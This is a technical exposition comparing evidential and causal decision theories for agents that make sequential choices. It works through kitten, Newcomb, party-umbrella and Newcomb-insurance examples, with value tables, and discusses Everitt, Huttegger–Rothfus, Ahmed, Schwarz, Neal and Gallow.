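Take a fixed policy π and a lifetime of m steps. If h is the history so far, then hae is the history after the agent has taken action a and received percept e. The action-evidential value of taking a after h, and following π from then on, is

V_act(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V_act(hae)].

Here V_act(hae) is the value of taking the action that π prescribes after hae, and it is zero after step m. For each percept, the agent adds the payoff to the value of what follows, then weights the sum by the percept's probability given the history and the next action.

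The policy-evidential value has the same form:

V_pol(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a, π) · [u(e) + V_pol(hae)].

The only change is the π after the bar. It stands for the event that every later action, up to step m, is the one π prescribes for the history at that point. At step m there are no later actions, so the two theories agree there.

Suppose the agent meets a kitten on each of two days. As before, half the population has the parasite, infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, and the two choices are independent given whether the agent is infected. An infected agent falls ill after the first day, which has a utility of −10. To evaluate the policy of refusing both kittens, SAEDT conditions on the first refusal alone, so the probability of illness is 0.2 and the policy is worth −2. SPEDT conditions on both refusals. An infected agent refuses twice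 with probability 0.04 and a healthy one with probability 0.64, so the probability of illness is 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.06, and the policy is worth about −0.59.

The argument for SPEDT is that SAEDT ignores available information. An agent that has settled on a policy knows what it plans to do on the second day, and if that choice is evidence about its health, it can use the evidence now. The drawback is that the agent predicts a percept from actions it takes after receiving that percept. Everitt and colleagues call this an atemporal conditional. They add that the policy-evidential agent relies on thought experiments about what it would do in various situations, most of which never arise.

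### Action-evidential planning is ordinary planning

The weights μ(e | h, a) in the SAEDT formula do not depend on what the agent intends to do after e. One can therefore compute them all in advance and treat them as defining an ordinary environment, which responds to action a after history h with percept e with probability μ(e | h, a). The SAEDT value of a policy is its expected payoff in that environment.

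Backward induction therefore works as usual. Replacing the plan for some history hae with a better one raises the total by the improvement times μ(e | h, a) and changes nothing else. The best plan for the whole lifetime must therefore consist of best plans for each later history, except histories of probability zero, where the plan doesn't affect the total. So the policy that backward induction finds also has the highest value at the start, and an SAEDT agent never regrets its plan.

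*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which builds its own agents on SAEDT, notes that an ordinary agent that believed in this one computed environment would behave identically but would be certain what kind of world it was in. The original agent is uncertain, and it learns about its world from its own actions as well as its percepts.

The agent needs the hidden state only to work out μ(e | h, a), so two models with different hidden states but the same probabilities for actions and percepts give the same SAEDT values. Everitt and colleagues point out that the same is true of SPEDT. A modeller who is unsure whether to treat some uncertainty as a hidden fact or as chance can therefore choose either without affecting what an evidential agent does.

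### Policy-evidential planning conditions on agreement

The SPEDT formula also has a simple meaning, but a different one. Consider a lifetime of two steps. The agent weights the first percept by μ(e₁ | a₁, π), and the second by μ(e₂ | a₁, e₁, a₂), where a₂ is the action that π prescribes after e₁. Once e₁ has happened, agreeing with π just means taking a₂, so the second weight is also the probability of e₂ given e₁ and agreement with π. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the two weights is

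μ(e₁, e₂ | the agent's actions agree with π).

The same cancellation works for any number of steps, so the SPEDT value of a policy is the expected sum of payoffs, given that the agent's actions in the actual history agree with the policy.

Bayes' rule shows how this changes the weight of a single percept:

μ(e | h, a, π) = μ(e | h, a) · μ(later agreement | h, a, e) / μ(later agreement | h, a).

A percept becomes more probable if the agent is likely to act as planned after receiving it, and less probable otherwise. The probability of departing from the plan comes from μ, which must give every action a nonzero probability.

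The event that the agent follows the policy must also have positive probability. If each of two actions has probability one half at every step, the chance that an agent follows a given policy for 20 steps is about one in a million, and over an unlimited lifetime it is zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore define SPEDT only for finite lifetimes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, whose agents plan without a last step, leaves SPEDT aside as hard to formalise in its setting.

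Because the weights now depend on later choices, improving the plan for one history can lower the value of the whole policy. In the two-kitten example, the agent knows by the second day whether it is ill. Petting the second kitten then adds 1 to its utility and gives no further evidence about illness, so the agent pets it. But infected and healthy agents are equally likely to refuse the first kitten and pet the second (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), so this policy leaves the chance of illness at one half and is worth −5 + 1 = −4. Refusing both kittens is worth −0.59 at the start, but the agent will not keep to that policy, and the best one it will keep to is worth −4.

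Everitt and colleagues require their agents to adopt a time-consistent policy, so SPEDT prescribes the plan worth −4. Backward induction still finds this plan, because an action's value depends only on the later part of the policy, which is already fixed when the calculation reaches that action. SPEDT as they define it is a sophisticated theory, in the sense used earlier for impatient agents. A resolute agent, which chooses the best plan at the start and keeps it whatever happens, would refuse both kittens if it had the same value function. Updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, recommends roughly this approach.

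### Newcomb's problem with a look inside

In one of the 2015 paper's sequential examples, the agent may first look into the opaque box, at no cost, and then take one box or both. The predictor forecasts the final choice with an error rate of 0.01 whether or not the agent looks. The agent is equally likely to look whether the box is full or empty, so the choice to look is not evidence about the contents. The agent has six possible policies.

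| Policy | Value under SAEDT | Value under SPEDT |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Look, take one box only if the opaque box is full | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if the opaque box is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 |

If the agent doesn't look, it learns nothing before its final choice, and both theories assign the same values as in the ordinary version of the problem. If it looks, SAEDT conditions only on the decision to look, so the chance of a full box is one half. SPEDT also conditions on what the agent will do afterwards. The agent follows the plan of looking and taking one box with probability 0.99 if the box is full and 0.01 if it is empty, so under this plan it expects to see the million with probability 0.99. The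 last two policies are equally likely whether the box is full or empty, so conditioning on either leaves the chance of a full box at one half.

Once the agent has seen the contents, taking both boxes pays 1,000 more and gives it no new evidence about what they contain, so both theories recommend taking both. The only policy that involves looking and that the agent can keep to is therefore the one in the fourth row. The SAEDT agent would pay up to 990,000 − 501,000 = 489,000 to avoid a free look. The SPEDT agent would pay up to 990,000 − 11,000 = 979,000, because its later choice to take both boxes is evidence that it would find the opaque box empty. If not looking costs 700,000, the SPEDT agent pays to avoid looking, while the SAEDT agent looks.

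Suppose the agent has to look, but can first buy a device that makes it take one box. By its own figures, the SPEDT agent should pay up to 979,000 for the device, because it values looking and taking one box at 990,000 and knows it won't take one box without the device. The SAEDT agent wouldn't pay anything, because it values looking and taking one box at 1,000 less than looking and taking both.

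SAEDT is ordinary planning, yet it leads an agent to pay to stay ignorant. An ordinary planner never loses by looking for free at something its actions can't affect, but in the environment that SAEDT computes, the agent's actions do affect the box. The agent plans as if a machine tossed a coin to decide the box's contents when the agent looked, and otherwise set them after the choice, to match that choice 99% of the time. Any sensible planner would refuse to look under those conditions.

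The SPEDT estimate of looking seems better if the predictor forecasts what this agent will do. An agent that always takes both boxes after looking will nearly always find the opaque box empty, so it should expect about 11,000, not 501,000. The SAEDT agent can work out that it will take both, and it knows that the predictor is reliable, but it doesn't combine these facts until the box is open. Everitt and colleagues consider the winning behaviour here to be taking one box in every case and being indifferent about looking, whereas both evidential agents take one box only because they have avoided finding out what is in the opaque box.

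### Why the best plan does not last

A result from philosophy explains what goes wrong for SPEDT. Jeffrey's evidential theory ranks propositions by how good it would be to learn that they are true. In *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) ask what kind of proposition a plan is, if an agent is to rank plans in the same way. A plan consists of conditional instructions, such as "if the box is full, take one box". The simplest reading treats each instruction as a material conditional, which is false only if the condition holds and the agent does something else. A plan is then equivalent to a list of the ways things could turn out if the agent follows it, joined by "or".

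Huttegger and Rothfus call an agent dynamically consistent if, when it judges a plan best at the start, it still judges the rest of the plan best at any later point the plan leads to. They credit Rothfus with proving in 2020 that an agent that follows Jeffrey's theory can violate this requirement if plans are material conditionals. One plan can be worse than another in every situation and still be better news overall, because learning that the agent follows it is evidence that the agent is in a good situation.

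Newcomb's problem with looking has this form. Taking both boxes is better whether the box is full or empty. But "the box is full and the agent takes one box, or it is empty and the agent takes one box" is good news, because nearly all of its probability lies on the first case. The corresponding statement about taking both boxes is bad news, because if it is true, the box is almost certainly empty. SPEDT conditions on an event of this kind, since it considers only whether the history that occurs agrees with the policy.

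Huttegger and Rothfus think the problem matters even to those who reject evidential theory as a guide to action. Many causal theorists accept Jeffrey's formula as a measure of how welcome news is, and a person who finds one plan better news than another on Monday shouldn't reverse that judgment on Tuesday merely by carrying out the plan. Everitt and colleagues avoid the reversal by excluding plans that the agent will not keep to, but this does not change how SPEDT values the remaining plans.

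### Seeing the doctor

The paper's other example for the two evidential theories is a sequential version of the kitten problem, with the same rates of infection and petting. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any infection. Infected and healthy agents are equally likely to go. An infected agent that doesn't go has a 0.8 probability of falling sick at once, in which case it loses 10 and never meets a kitten. All other agents meet a kitten. Petting it brings 1, and an infected agent that has met a kitten then falls sick and loses 10.

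Backward induction starts with the last decision, whether to pet the kitten. Among agents that skip the doctor, 10% are infected and meet a kitten, and 50% are healthy and meet one, so meeting a kitten lowers the probability of infection from 1/2 to 1/6. Refusing to pet it lowers the probability further, to 1/21, and petting it raises the probability to 4/9. Refusing is then worth −10/21 (about −0.48), and petting is worth −31/9 (about −3.44). Refusing is the better choice under both theories, which can't differ here because no later actions remain.

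The first step is where they part. To SAEDT, an agent that skips the doctor falls sick at once with probability 0.4 and meets a kitten with probability 0.6. Skipping is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.29.

Going to the doctor is worth −4, so the SAEDT agent goes.

SPEDT adjusts the probabilities of the two percepts by the chance that the agent then acts as planned. After meeting a kitten, the agent refuses it with probability 0.7, averaged over its possible states of health. After falling sick it has no real choice left, but the model requires an action at every step. Leike and Everitt fill the gap in their code with two empty actions, each of probability 0.5, and have the policy choose one of them. The adjusted weights are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for sickness and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for a kitten, so the probability of falling sick at once is 0.2 / 0.62 = 10/31. Skipping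 the doctor is worth

(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.55,

and the SPEDT agent stays away.

The appendix of the 2015 paper misprints the probability of sickness as 20/31 when deriving it. The correct value is 10/31, because the probability of a kitten is 21/31 and the two must add up to 1. Using 20/31 would reverse the verdict, since the expected utility of skipping the doctor would be about −6.8. The paper's final calculation uses 10/31, and the code also returns −110/31.

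In Everitt and colleagues' explanation of the result, the policy-evidential agent knows from the start that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of health, and so sees less need for a doctor. The action-evidential agent does not draw this conclusion until it meets the kitten.

Because the SAEDT agent doesn't treat later actions as evidence until it chooses them, its beliefs shift in a way it can predict. If it skips the doctor, it has a 40% chance of learning that it is infected and a 60% chance of refusing the kitten, after which its probability of infection is 1/21. The average is 3/7. The agent now believes that it is infected with probability 1/2, but it can foresee that following its own policy will lower this to 3/7 on average. An agent that treated its plan as settled would expect its future belief to equal its present one on average. This holds for SPEDT, whose probability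 of infection given the plan is 11/31 at the start and 11/31 on average at the end.

### The action that pays nothing

The SPEDT figure depends on a number that appears to have nothing to do with the problem. The agent that has fallen sick takes one of two empty actions, neither of which has any effect on its payoff. Let p be the probability that μ gives to the one the policy prescribes. The 2015 paper uses p = 0.5 and does not examine other values, but the definitions allow any p between 0 and 1. Repeating the calculation with p in place of 0.5, the value of skipping the doctor and refusing the kitten is

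−10 · (0.01 + 0.2p) / (0.21 + 0.2p).

The 0.01 comes from infected agents that meet a kitten and refuse it, the 0.2p from infected agents that fall sick and then take the prescribed empty action, and the remaining 0.2 in the denominator from healthy agents that refuse. The factor of one half for the decision to skip the doctor appears in all three terms and cancels.

| p | Probability of falling sick at once | Value of skipping the doctor | SPEDT recommends |
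|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −1.30 | skipping |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | −2.00 | skipping |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | −3.55 | skipping |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | −4.29 | the doctor |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | −4.87 | the doctor |
| close to 1 | 0.49 | −5.12 | the doctor |

The recommendation changes at p ≈ 0.62. At p = 0.7, the agent is as likely to act as planned after falling sick as after meeting a kitten, so conditioning on the plan does not favour either percept. SPEDT therefore gives the same value as SAEDT, −30/7.

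As p approaches 1, the policy of refusing the kitten even becomes slight evidence of infection. A healthy agent agrees with the policy with probability 0.8. An infected agent agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, because if it falls sick it never meets a kitten and so can't break the policy by petting one. At p = 0.5, the policy-evidential agent therefore takes the policy as evidence of health because of the empty action. Half of the infected agents that fall sick choose the wrong empty action and so fail to agree with the policy, although they never had to decide whether to pet a kitten.

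The published explanation does fit one value of p, 0.2. This is the value if the empty action records what the sick agent would have done had it met a kitten, because infected agents would have refused with probability 0.2. An agent that would refuse is then infected with probability 0.2, as in the original kitten problem, and skipping the doctor is worth −2, not −3.55. In this version the agent does reason from the kind of agent it is, and it still skips the doctor. But the modeler has to add the agent's disposition to the model, because the event that its actions agree with the policy does not include it.

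The choice of empty action also lets the agent manipulate its own forecast. Everitt and colleagues ask whether an SPEDT agent could make rain look unlikely by planning to do something highly improbable if it rained. They answer no, arguing that most such policies would not be time-consistent. When it did rain, the improbable action would usually not be the best one, so the agent would drop the plan.

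Their reply does not cover ties, and the empty actions are tied at zero. Suppose μ gives one of them probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the agent's policy is to take the more probable action after falling sick, skipping the doctor is worth −4.87, so it should go. If its policy is to take the less probable one, skipping is worth −1.30, so it should not go. Both policies satisfy the definition of an optimal and time-consistent policy, so SPEDT does not determine whether the agent should see the doctor until the tie is broken.

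Breaking ties in favour of the higher value at the start would make matters worse. The less probable of the two actions never has a probability above 0.5, so an agent that plans to take it always values skipping at −3.55 or more and always stays away. With ten equally probable empty actions instead of two, each would have p = 0.1 and every available policy would make sickness look unlikely, although neither the tie-breaking rule nor the number of empty actions affects how often agents fall sick.

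If the empty actions are an artefact, a careful modeller could give them probabilities that cancel out. Setting p to 0.7 would do so here, but to find that number the modeller must first work out how likely the agent is to refuse a kitten.

### Plans that fit an unlikely day

The problem can also arise without ties, as in a different kind of example. A host can hold a party outdoors or move it indoors, which lowers the host's utility by 3. A fair coin decides the weather, and rain lowers the host's utility by 10 if the party is outdoors. After seeing the weather, the host decides whether to carry an umbrella on the way home, which adds 1 to utility in rain and subtracts 1 in sunshine. The host tends to forget umbrellas, and μ assigns a probability of 0.1 to carrying one in either weather.

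The best plan for the walk home is to carry the umbrella if it rains and leave it if the sun shines. Neither choice is a tie, so the host will keep to the plan. But the host acts as planned with probability 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in sunshine. Under SPEDT, conditioning on agreement with the plan gives a probability of rain of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1. The outdoor party is then worth −10 × 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.9 and the indoor one −3 + 0.1 = −2.9, so the host stays outdoors. Under SAEDT, the probability of rain stays at 0.5, which makes the outdoor party worth −4.5 and the indoor one −2.5, so the host moves the party indoors.

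There is no hidden state here, and the host carries an umbrella equally often in both kinds of weather, so the choice isn't evidence of anything. Everitt and colleagues observe that SPEDT can give a different answer from the other theories even when the agent is certain of the hidden state. In this case SPEDT's answer is plainly wrong. The host picks the best action in each kind of weather and isn't trying to manipulate the forecast. The forecast shifts because the best action in rain is one to which μ assigns a low probability.

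The action probabilities mean something different in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor responds to the agent's policy, so the policy is real evidence about the box. The 0.1 for the umbrella describes lapses, and resolving to carry an umbrella neither changes the weather nor reveals anything about it. SPEDT's formula treats both kinds of probability the same way.

Huttegger and Rothfus recommend reading the instructions in a plan as indicative conditionals instead of material ones. To assess "if it rains, carry the umbrella", the agent supposes that it does in fact rain and asks how good it would be to carry the umbrella. They report a close connection between this reading and dynamic consistency. If, on this reading, an instruction for rain does not change the probability of rain, then μ(e | h, a, π) becomes μ(e | h, a), and SPEDT becomes SAEDT. The host then moves the party indoors,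 and the empty actions no longer matter. But an agent that has to look into Newcomb's box then expects to find the million half the time, even though it knows that it will take both boxes and that the predictor has very probably foreseen this.

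## Treating actions as interventions (2015, with later objections)

Everitt and colleagues also extended causal decision theory, which treats an action as an intervention from outside, to many steps. In sequential causal decision theory (SCDT), the value of taking action a after history h, and following policy π from then on, is

V_cau(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V_cau(hae)].

The only difference from SAEDT is that do(a) replaces a in the probability of the next percept. The do-operator deletes the factor μ(a | s, h), so

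μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a).

The agent's past actions are part of h, so they still affect its belief about s.

### Intervening once or many times

Evidential decision theory has two versions because an agent can condition on its next action or on its whole policy. A causal agent seems to face a similar choice, since it could intervene on the next action alone or on every action its policy prescribes up to step m. Everitt and colleagues proved that both interventions give the next percept the same probability.

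The proof works backwards from the last step. Intervening on all the remaining actions deletes their factors from the model, which leaves, for each hidden state, one factor for each percept still to come. Summing over all the later percepts gives the probability of the next percept alone. Given all that came before, the probabilities of the possible last percepts add up to 1, so the last factor disappears. The factor before it then disappears for the same reason, and so on until only the next percept's factor remains, which gives the formula above.

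SPEDT doesn't simplify this way because conditioning keeps the factors for the later actions. Under SPEDT, for example, the party host's umbrella plan lowered the probability of rain to 0.1. An SCDT host with the same plan keeps the probability at 0.5 and moves the party indoors.

Everitt and colleagues concluded that causal theory has only one natural extension to many steps.

### Three beliefs about the hidden state

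They also wrote each theory's prediction of the next percept as an average over hidden states:

SAEDT: Σₛ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)

SPEDT: Σₛ μ(s | h, π) · μ(e | s, h, π)

SCDT: Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a).

In the two-kitten example, when an agent considers refusing both kittens, the probability of illness is 0.5 under SCDT, 0.2 under SAEDT and about 0.06 under SPEDT.

SAEDT and SCDT differ only in the weights on the hidden states. If only one hidden state is possible, its weight is 1 under both theories, so they agree. SPEDT can still give a different answer, as in the party example, because the policy also appears in its second factor.

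### Signing a contract before the prediction

In another version of Newcomb's problem from the paper, the agent can act before the predictor does. It can pay 300,000 dollars to sign a contract that fines it 2,000 dollars if it takes both boxes. After signing, the agent would get 1,000 dollars less by taking both boxes than by taking one, so the predictor expects it to take one and puts in the million.

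| Policy | Value under SAEDT and SPEDT | Value under SCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The SCDT agent signs and takes one box. The evidential agents would take one box anyway, so they don't need the contract. If the predictor has already filled the boxes, the SCDT agent refuses to sign, because signing can't cause the predictor to add the million.

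An SCDT agent underestimates what the contract is worth to it. It values refusing at 501,000, so it would pay at most 1,000,000 − 501,000 = 499,000 to sign. But an agent that refuses and then takes both boxes should expect about 11,000, as in the version with a look inside. The figure of 501,000 assumes an even chance that the predictor mistakes the agent for a one-boxer. If the agent starts out more than 69.9% sure of this mistake, it values refusing at more than 700,000 and doesn't sign.

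### Hidden facts and chance

Everitt and colleagues point out that SCDT depends on which uncertainty the modeller puts in the hidden state. Any environment model can be rewritten with only one possible hidden state, so that chance accounts for all the uncertainty, without changing the probability of any history.

In the rewritten version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability one half. Taking one box then yields the million with probability 0.99, and taking both yields it with probability 0.01. The evidential values are still 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Since there is only one hidden state, SCDT now assigns the same values and takes one box. When the kitten problem is rewritten in the same way, SCDT refuses the kitten, because refusing has a value of −2 and accepting has a value of −7.

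The rewritten model wrongly implies that the agent's choice causes the box to be filled. A modeller who knows that the predictor acted first can reject it for that reason. But records of what agents did and received can't show which model is right, since both assign the same probability to any given record. An agent that learns its model from experience would need other evidence, such as occasions on which something outside it set its action. Everitt and colleagues describe finding a general principle for dividing uncertainty between hidden state and chance as an open problem.

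### A payout that comes one step later

Under SCDT, an agent choosing an action a treats a as an intervention only when it predicts the next percept. It treats a as evidence when it predicts all later percepts, because the next term in the formula, V_cau(hae), starts from a history in which a is a past action, and past actions count as evidence. This consequence doesn't appear in any of the paper's examples.

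Suppose Newcomb's boxes open one step late. At step 1 the agent takes one box or both and receives a blank percept with no payoff. At step 2 it takes an action that has no effect and is equally likely whether the opaque box is full or empty, and then it gets the money. If the agent took one box, the opaque box is full with probability μ(full | one box, blank) = 0.99. Under SCDT, one-boxing is therefore worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and the same calculation gives 11,000 for two-boxing. Leike and Everitt's code also weights the second percept by the belief that follows from the first action and percept, so it implies the same figures.

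| Choice | SCDT, payoff at once | SCDT, large payoff one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Pet the kitten | −4 | −7 |
| Refuse the kitten | −5 | −2 |

In the kitten rows, the pleasure of petting comes immediately and only the illness is delayed. In both problems, adding a single empty step reverses SCDT's choice and makes its values exactly equal to the evidential ones. The added step changes nothing about the boxes or the parasite, and the modeller chooses how long a step lasts.

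The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the theory. In one, all agents treat their past actions as evidence, but in the other, a causal agent doesn't treat its own actions as evidence at all. The definition matches the first description. The conflict doesn't affect the published examples, because any action in them that is evidence about the hidden state comes last and is rewarded immediately.

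### Plans that a later self rejects

A causal theorist can avoid the reversal by intervening on the whole plan when predicting every future percept, not only the next one. The agent works out what the plan would earn in each hidden state, then averages these amounts, weighted by its present belief in each state, μ(s | h). With the late payout, one-boxing is again worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. The proof about single and repeated interventions doesn't exclude this rule, because it concerns only the next percept. From the second percept on, the rule and SCDT can differ.

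Intervening on the whole plan is a problem because the agent may not keep to it. Suppose the agent meets a kitten today and tomorrow can choose a treatment that removes any infection, at a loss of 7. If it is infected and doesn't choose treatment, it loses 10 at the end of tomorrow. Infected and healthy agents are equally likely to choose treatment, and the other figures are the same as before.

Today the agent assigns probability 0.5 to being infected. Its best plan is to pet the kitten and skip the treatment, which is worth 1 − 5 = −4. By tomorrow, petting is a past action, and the agent's probability of infection has risen to 0.8. Skipping the treatment now has an expected loss of 8, so the agent takes the treatment, at a loss of 7. Judged from today, petting followed by treatment is worth 1 − 7 = −6.

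If the agent refuses the kitten, its probability of infection tomorrow will be 0.2 and it will skip the treatment, which is worth −5 by today's estimate. An agent that foresees this refuses the kitten. It doesn't treat petting as evidence of infection today, but it knows that if it petted the kitten, it would conclude tomorrow that it was infected and buy a treatment it now considers a waste of money.

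A third rule also excludes past actions as evidence, so the agent learns only from its percepts. After petting, it still assigns probability 0.5 to infection, skips the treatment as planned, and expects −4. Acting alone never changes its beliefs, so with a fixed lifetime it keeps its plans, like the controller of the pump. However, if petting is a symptom of infection in this agent, it ignores that evidence.

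The right rule depends on where the probabilities μ(a | s, h) come from. In *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), Pedro Ortega and colleagues considered sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in recorded sequences and can act by producing items themselves. Suppose a model learns from records of an engineer who knows which of two valves is leaking and always closes it. The model doesn't know which valve is leaking, so half the time it closes the left one. If it then treats that action as evidence about the leak, as it would if the engineer had acted, it becomes certain that the left valve was leaking and that the leak has stopped.

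Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions and propose to fix them by treating the model's own actions as interventions. This is the third rule. It is clearly right for the valves, because the recorded actions reflected the engineer's knowledge and the model's actions don't. It would be wrong for an agent whose actions do depend on the hidden state, such as one with a parasite that interferes with its decisions.

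There are therefore at least three ways to extend causal theory to many steps. They agree on every example in the 2015 paper, and the proof that led Everitt and colleagues to speak of a single extension doesn't distinguish between them.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, also uses the change in an action's status once it is past to argue against causal theory in general. He observes that causal theory ignores what an act indicates about things it doesn't cause, but that this information becomes relevant to later decisions once the agent has acted. He claims that a causal agent is therefore guaranteed to lose in some sequences of choices. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which some connections are irrelevant or invisible even though an observer can see them.

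His 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* has an earlier example, called Newcomb insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds 100 dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. After choosing, but before the opaque box is opened, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and betting that it was wrong wins 75 or loses 25. The total payoffs are as follows.

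| Choice and bet | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet on wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet on right | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet on wrong | 175 | −25 |

The agent has already chosen its boxes when it bets. If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, the agent should bet that the prediction was right. Knowing this, the agent compares only the first and third rows when it chooses its boxes. Let p be its probability that the predictor expected one box. If the agent does not treat its choice as evidence about the prediction, one-boxing is worth 200p − 75 and two-boxing is worth 25, so it takes one box if p is above one half and both boxes if p is below.

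Either way, the causal agent ends up with a sequence of choices that pays less than another available sequence. Taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong pays 50 more than taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, whatever the predictor expected. Likewise, taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong pays 50 more than taking both and betting that the predictor was right. Two-boxers often tell one-boxers that they could have done better by taking both boxes, and Ahmed argues that the same complaint applies to causal agents here.

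The complaint also applies to SCDT. The money arrives only after the bet, so an SCDT agent already counts its choice of boxes as evidence. With equal initial chances and a predictor that errs with probability 0.01, the agent values one-boxing at 123 and two-boxing at 25. It therefore takes one box and bets on right, as an evidential agent would.

However, the case doesn't show that causal theory accepts a sure loss. Taking both boxes and betting on right always gains 25, and taking one box and betting on right nearly always gains 125. If the predictor is accurate, the four rows of the table pay 125, 75, 25 and −25, so the agent that could have done better still earns the most. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) reports that Ahmed acknowledges the same complaint applies to evidential theory. The example counts more against the complaint than against causal theory.

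### The agent controls only its present choice

Wolfgang Schwarz replies to Ahmed in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He accepts that an agent should make the most of its present situation, but holds that this doesn't apply to a sequence of choices, because the agent can't make its later choices now and should treat them like another person's. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

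Schwarz still finds the insurance case puzzling. The agent wants the same thing at both stages and learns nothing in between except what it has done. If it made both choices at once, it would never bet on right, because another row beats each of the two rows that include that bet. Causal theory's advice therefore depends on whether there is one decision or two. Schwarz thinks the advice should depend on this, because an agent that chooses at two times lacks some of the control that an agent choosing once has.

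Schwarz's follow-up post, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, lets the agent also toss a coin to choose its boxes. The predictor can foresee the decision to toss but not the result. An agent that can commit to a whole plan can't settle on taking one box and betting on right, because taking both boxes and betting on wrong would then look better. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet on wrong. This is worth 125 if the opaque box is full and 25 if it is empty, or 75 on average. An agent that decides step by step can settle on taking one box and betting on right, and gets 125.

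Being able to commit to a plan therefore makes this agent poorer. Schwarz explains that the predictor offers better options to agents that decide step by step. If the contents of the box are held fixed, the coin plan does at least as well, since it also pays 125 if the box is full, and 25 instead of −75 if it is empty. An agent offered the ability to commit should decline it, whereas the SCDT agent with the contract paid 300,000 to bind itself.

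An agent following the version of causal theory that Schwarz prefers can also abandon a plan halfway. An act is stable if it has the highest causal value once the agent is sure it will choose that act, and this agent picks the stable act with the best prospects. In Schwarz's example, the agent can press or ignore each of two buttons, one after the other. If the predictor expected it to press only the first, pressing neither pays 15 and anything else pays 12. If the predictor expected anything else, pressing both pays 10 and anything else pays nothing. Pressing only the first button isn't a stable plan, because pressing neither would pay 3 more. The only stable plan is to press both, for 10. Once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes stable. Stopping pays 12, so the agent drops its plan and ends up better off.

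Schwarz proves that if causal theory instead permits any stable act, not only the best one, the rest of a permissible plan stays permissible as the agent carries it out. The proof assumes that the agent receives no relevant information about the world between choices.

### Whether the insurance case could happen

Neal objects that the insurance case can't occur by any realistic means. It requires a predictor that is right more than 75% of the time, because otherwise nobody should bet that the predictor is right. He thinks ordinary Newcomb problems can occur, since a predictor could do somewhat better than chance by sorting people into categories and recording what earlier participants in each category did. He holds that taking both boxes is right in that situation.

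According to Neal, participants who compare whole sequences would be too erratic for any sorting into categories to predict their choices three times out of four. A participant who leans towards taking both boxes comes to think that the predictor expected this, and then prefers to take one box and bet that the predictor was wrong. But leaning towards one box makes it look better to take both and make the same bet. Neal imagines a participant with a button that switches the recorded choice back and forth until a clock stops at an unknown moment. The participant keeps switching, so the final choice is one box about half the time.

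This objection works only against agents that choose a whole sequence at the start. Neal grants that an agent that works backwards from the bet reaches a choice that becomes more attractive as the agent leans towards it. However, he doubts that the agent's first impression of the prediction should determine its choice. A population of such agents might be predictable.

A predictor could also simulate its participants in detail, which Neal considers far-fetched for human beings. But if the participant is a program whose source code the predictor can read, the predictor could run it. Neal argues that such a participant can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and should give each possibility equal weight. Suppose the other one takes one box and bets on right. If the participant does the same, the original earns 125, whichever of the two the participant is. Taking both boxes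 and betting on wrong earns 175 if the participant is the original. If the participant is the simulation, its choice leads the predictor to expect the original to take both boxes, and the original gets −75. The average over these two possibilities is 50, compared with 125 for taking one box and betting on right.

Causal theory then recommends taking one box and betting on right, as evidential theory does, and gives the agent no reason to change its choice at the second stage. The argument works only if the simulation cares about the original's winnings and has experiences that feel the same as the original's. Neal bases the second condition on a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a mind is conscious. A predictor that reads a program without running it would not make the agent uncertain about whether it is the simulation.

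### Sequences that lose money

Other examples come closer to the guaranteed loss that Ahmed claims. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a decision in which causal theory appears to lead to exploitable behaviour and long-run poverty. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow describes a version with three boxes, A, B and C. The agent picks one and may then pay 60 dollars to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. A predictor that is always right has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. It left that box empty, put 100 dollars in the next one and an invoice for 100 dollars in the remaining one.

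Suppose the agent holds A and keeps it with probability x. If it keeps A, the predictor expected A and left it empty. If it exchanges A for B, the predictor expected B, so A contains the bill and B is empty. With the contents held fixed, keeping A is therefore worth 100x − 100, and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60. Exchanging is better by 40 whatever x is, so the causal agent pays 60 for an empty box, although it would have lost nothing by keeping A. The same happens with B and C.

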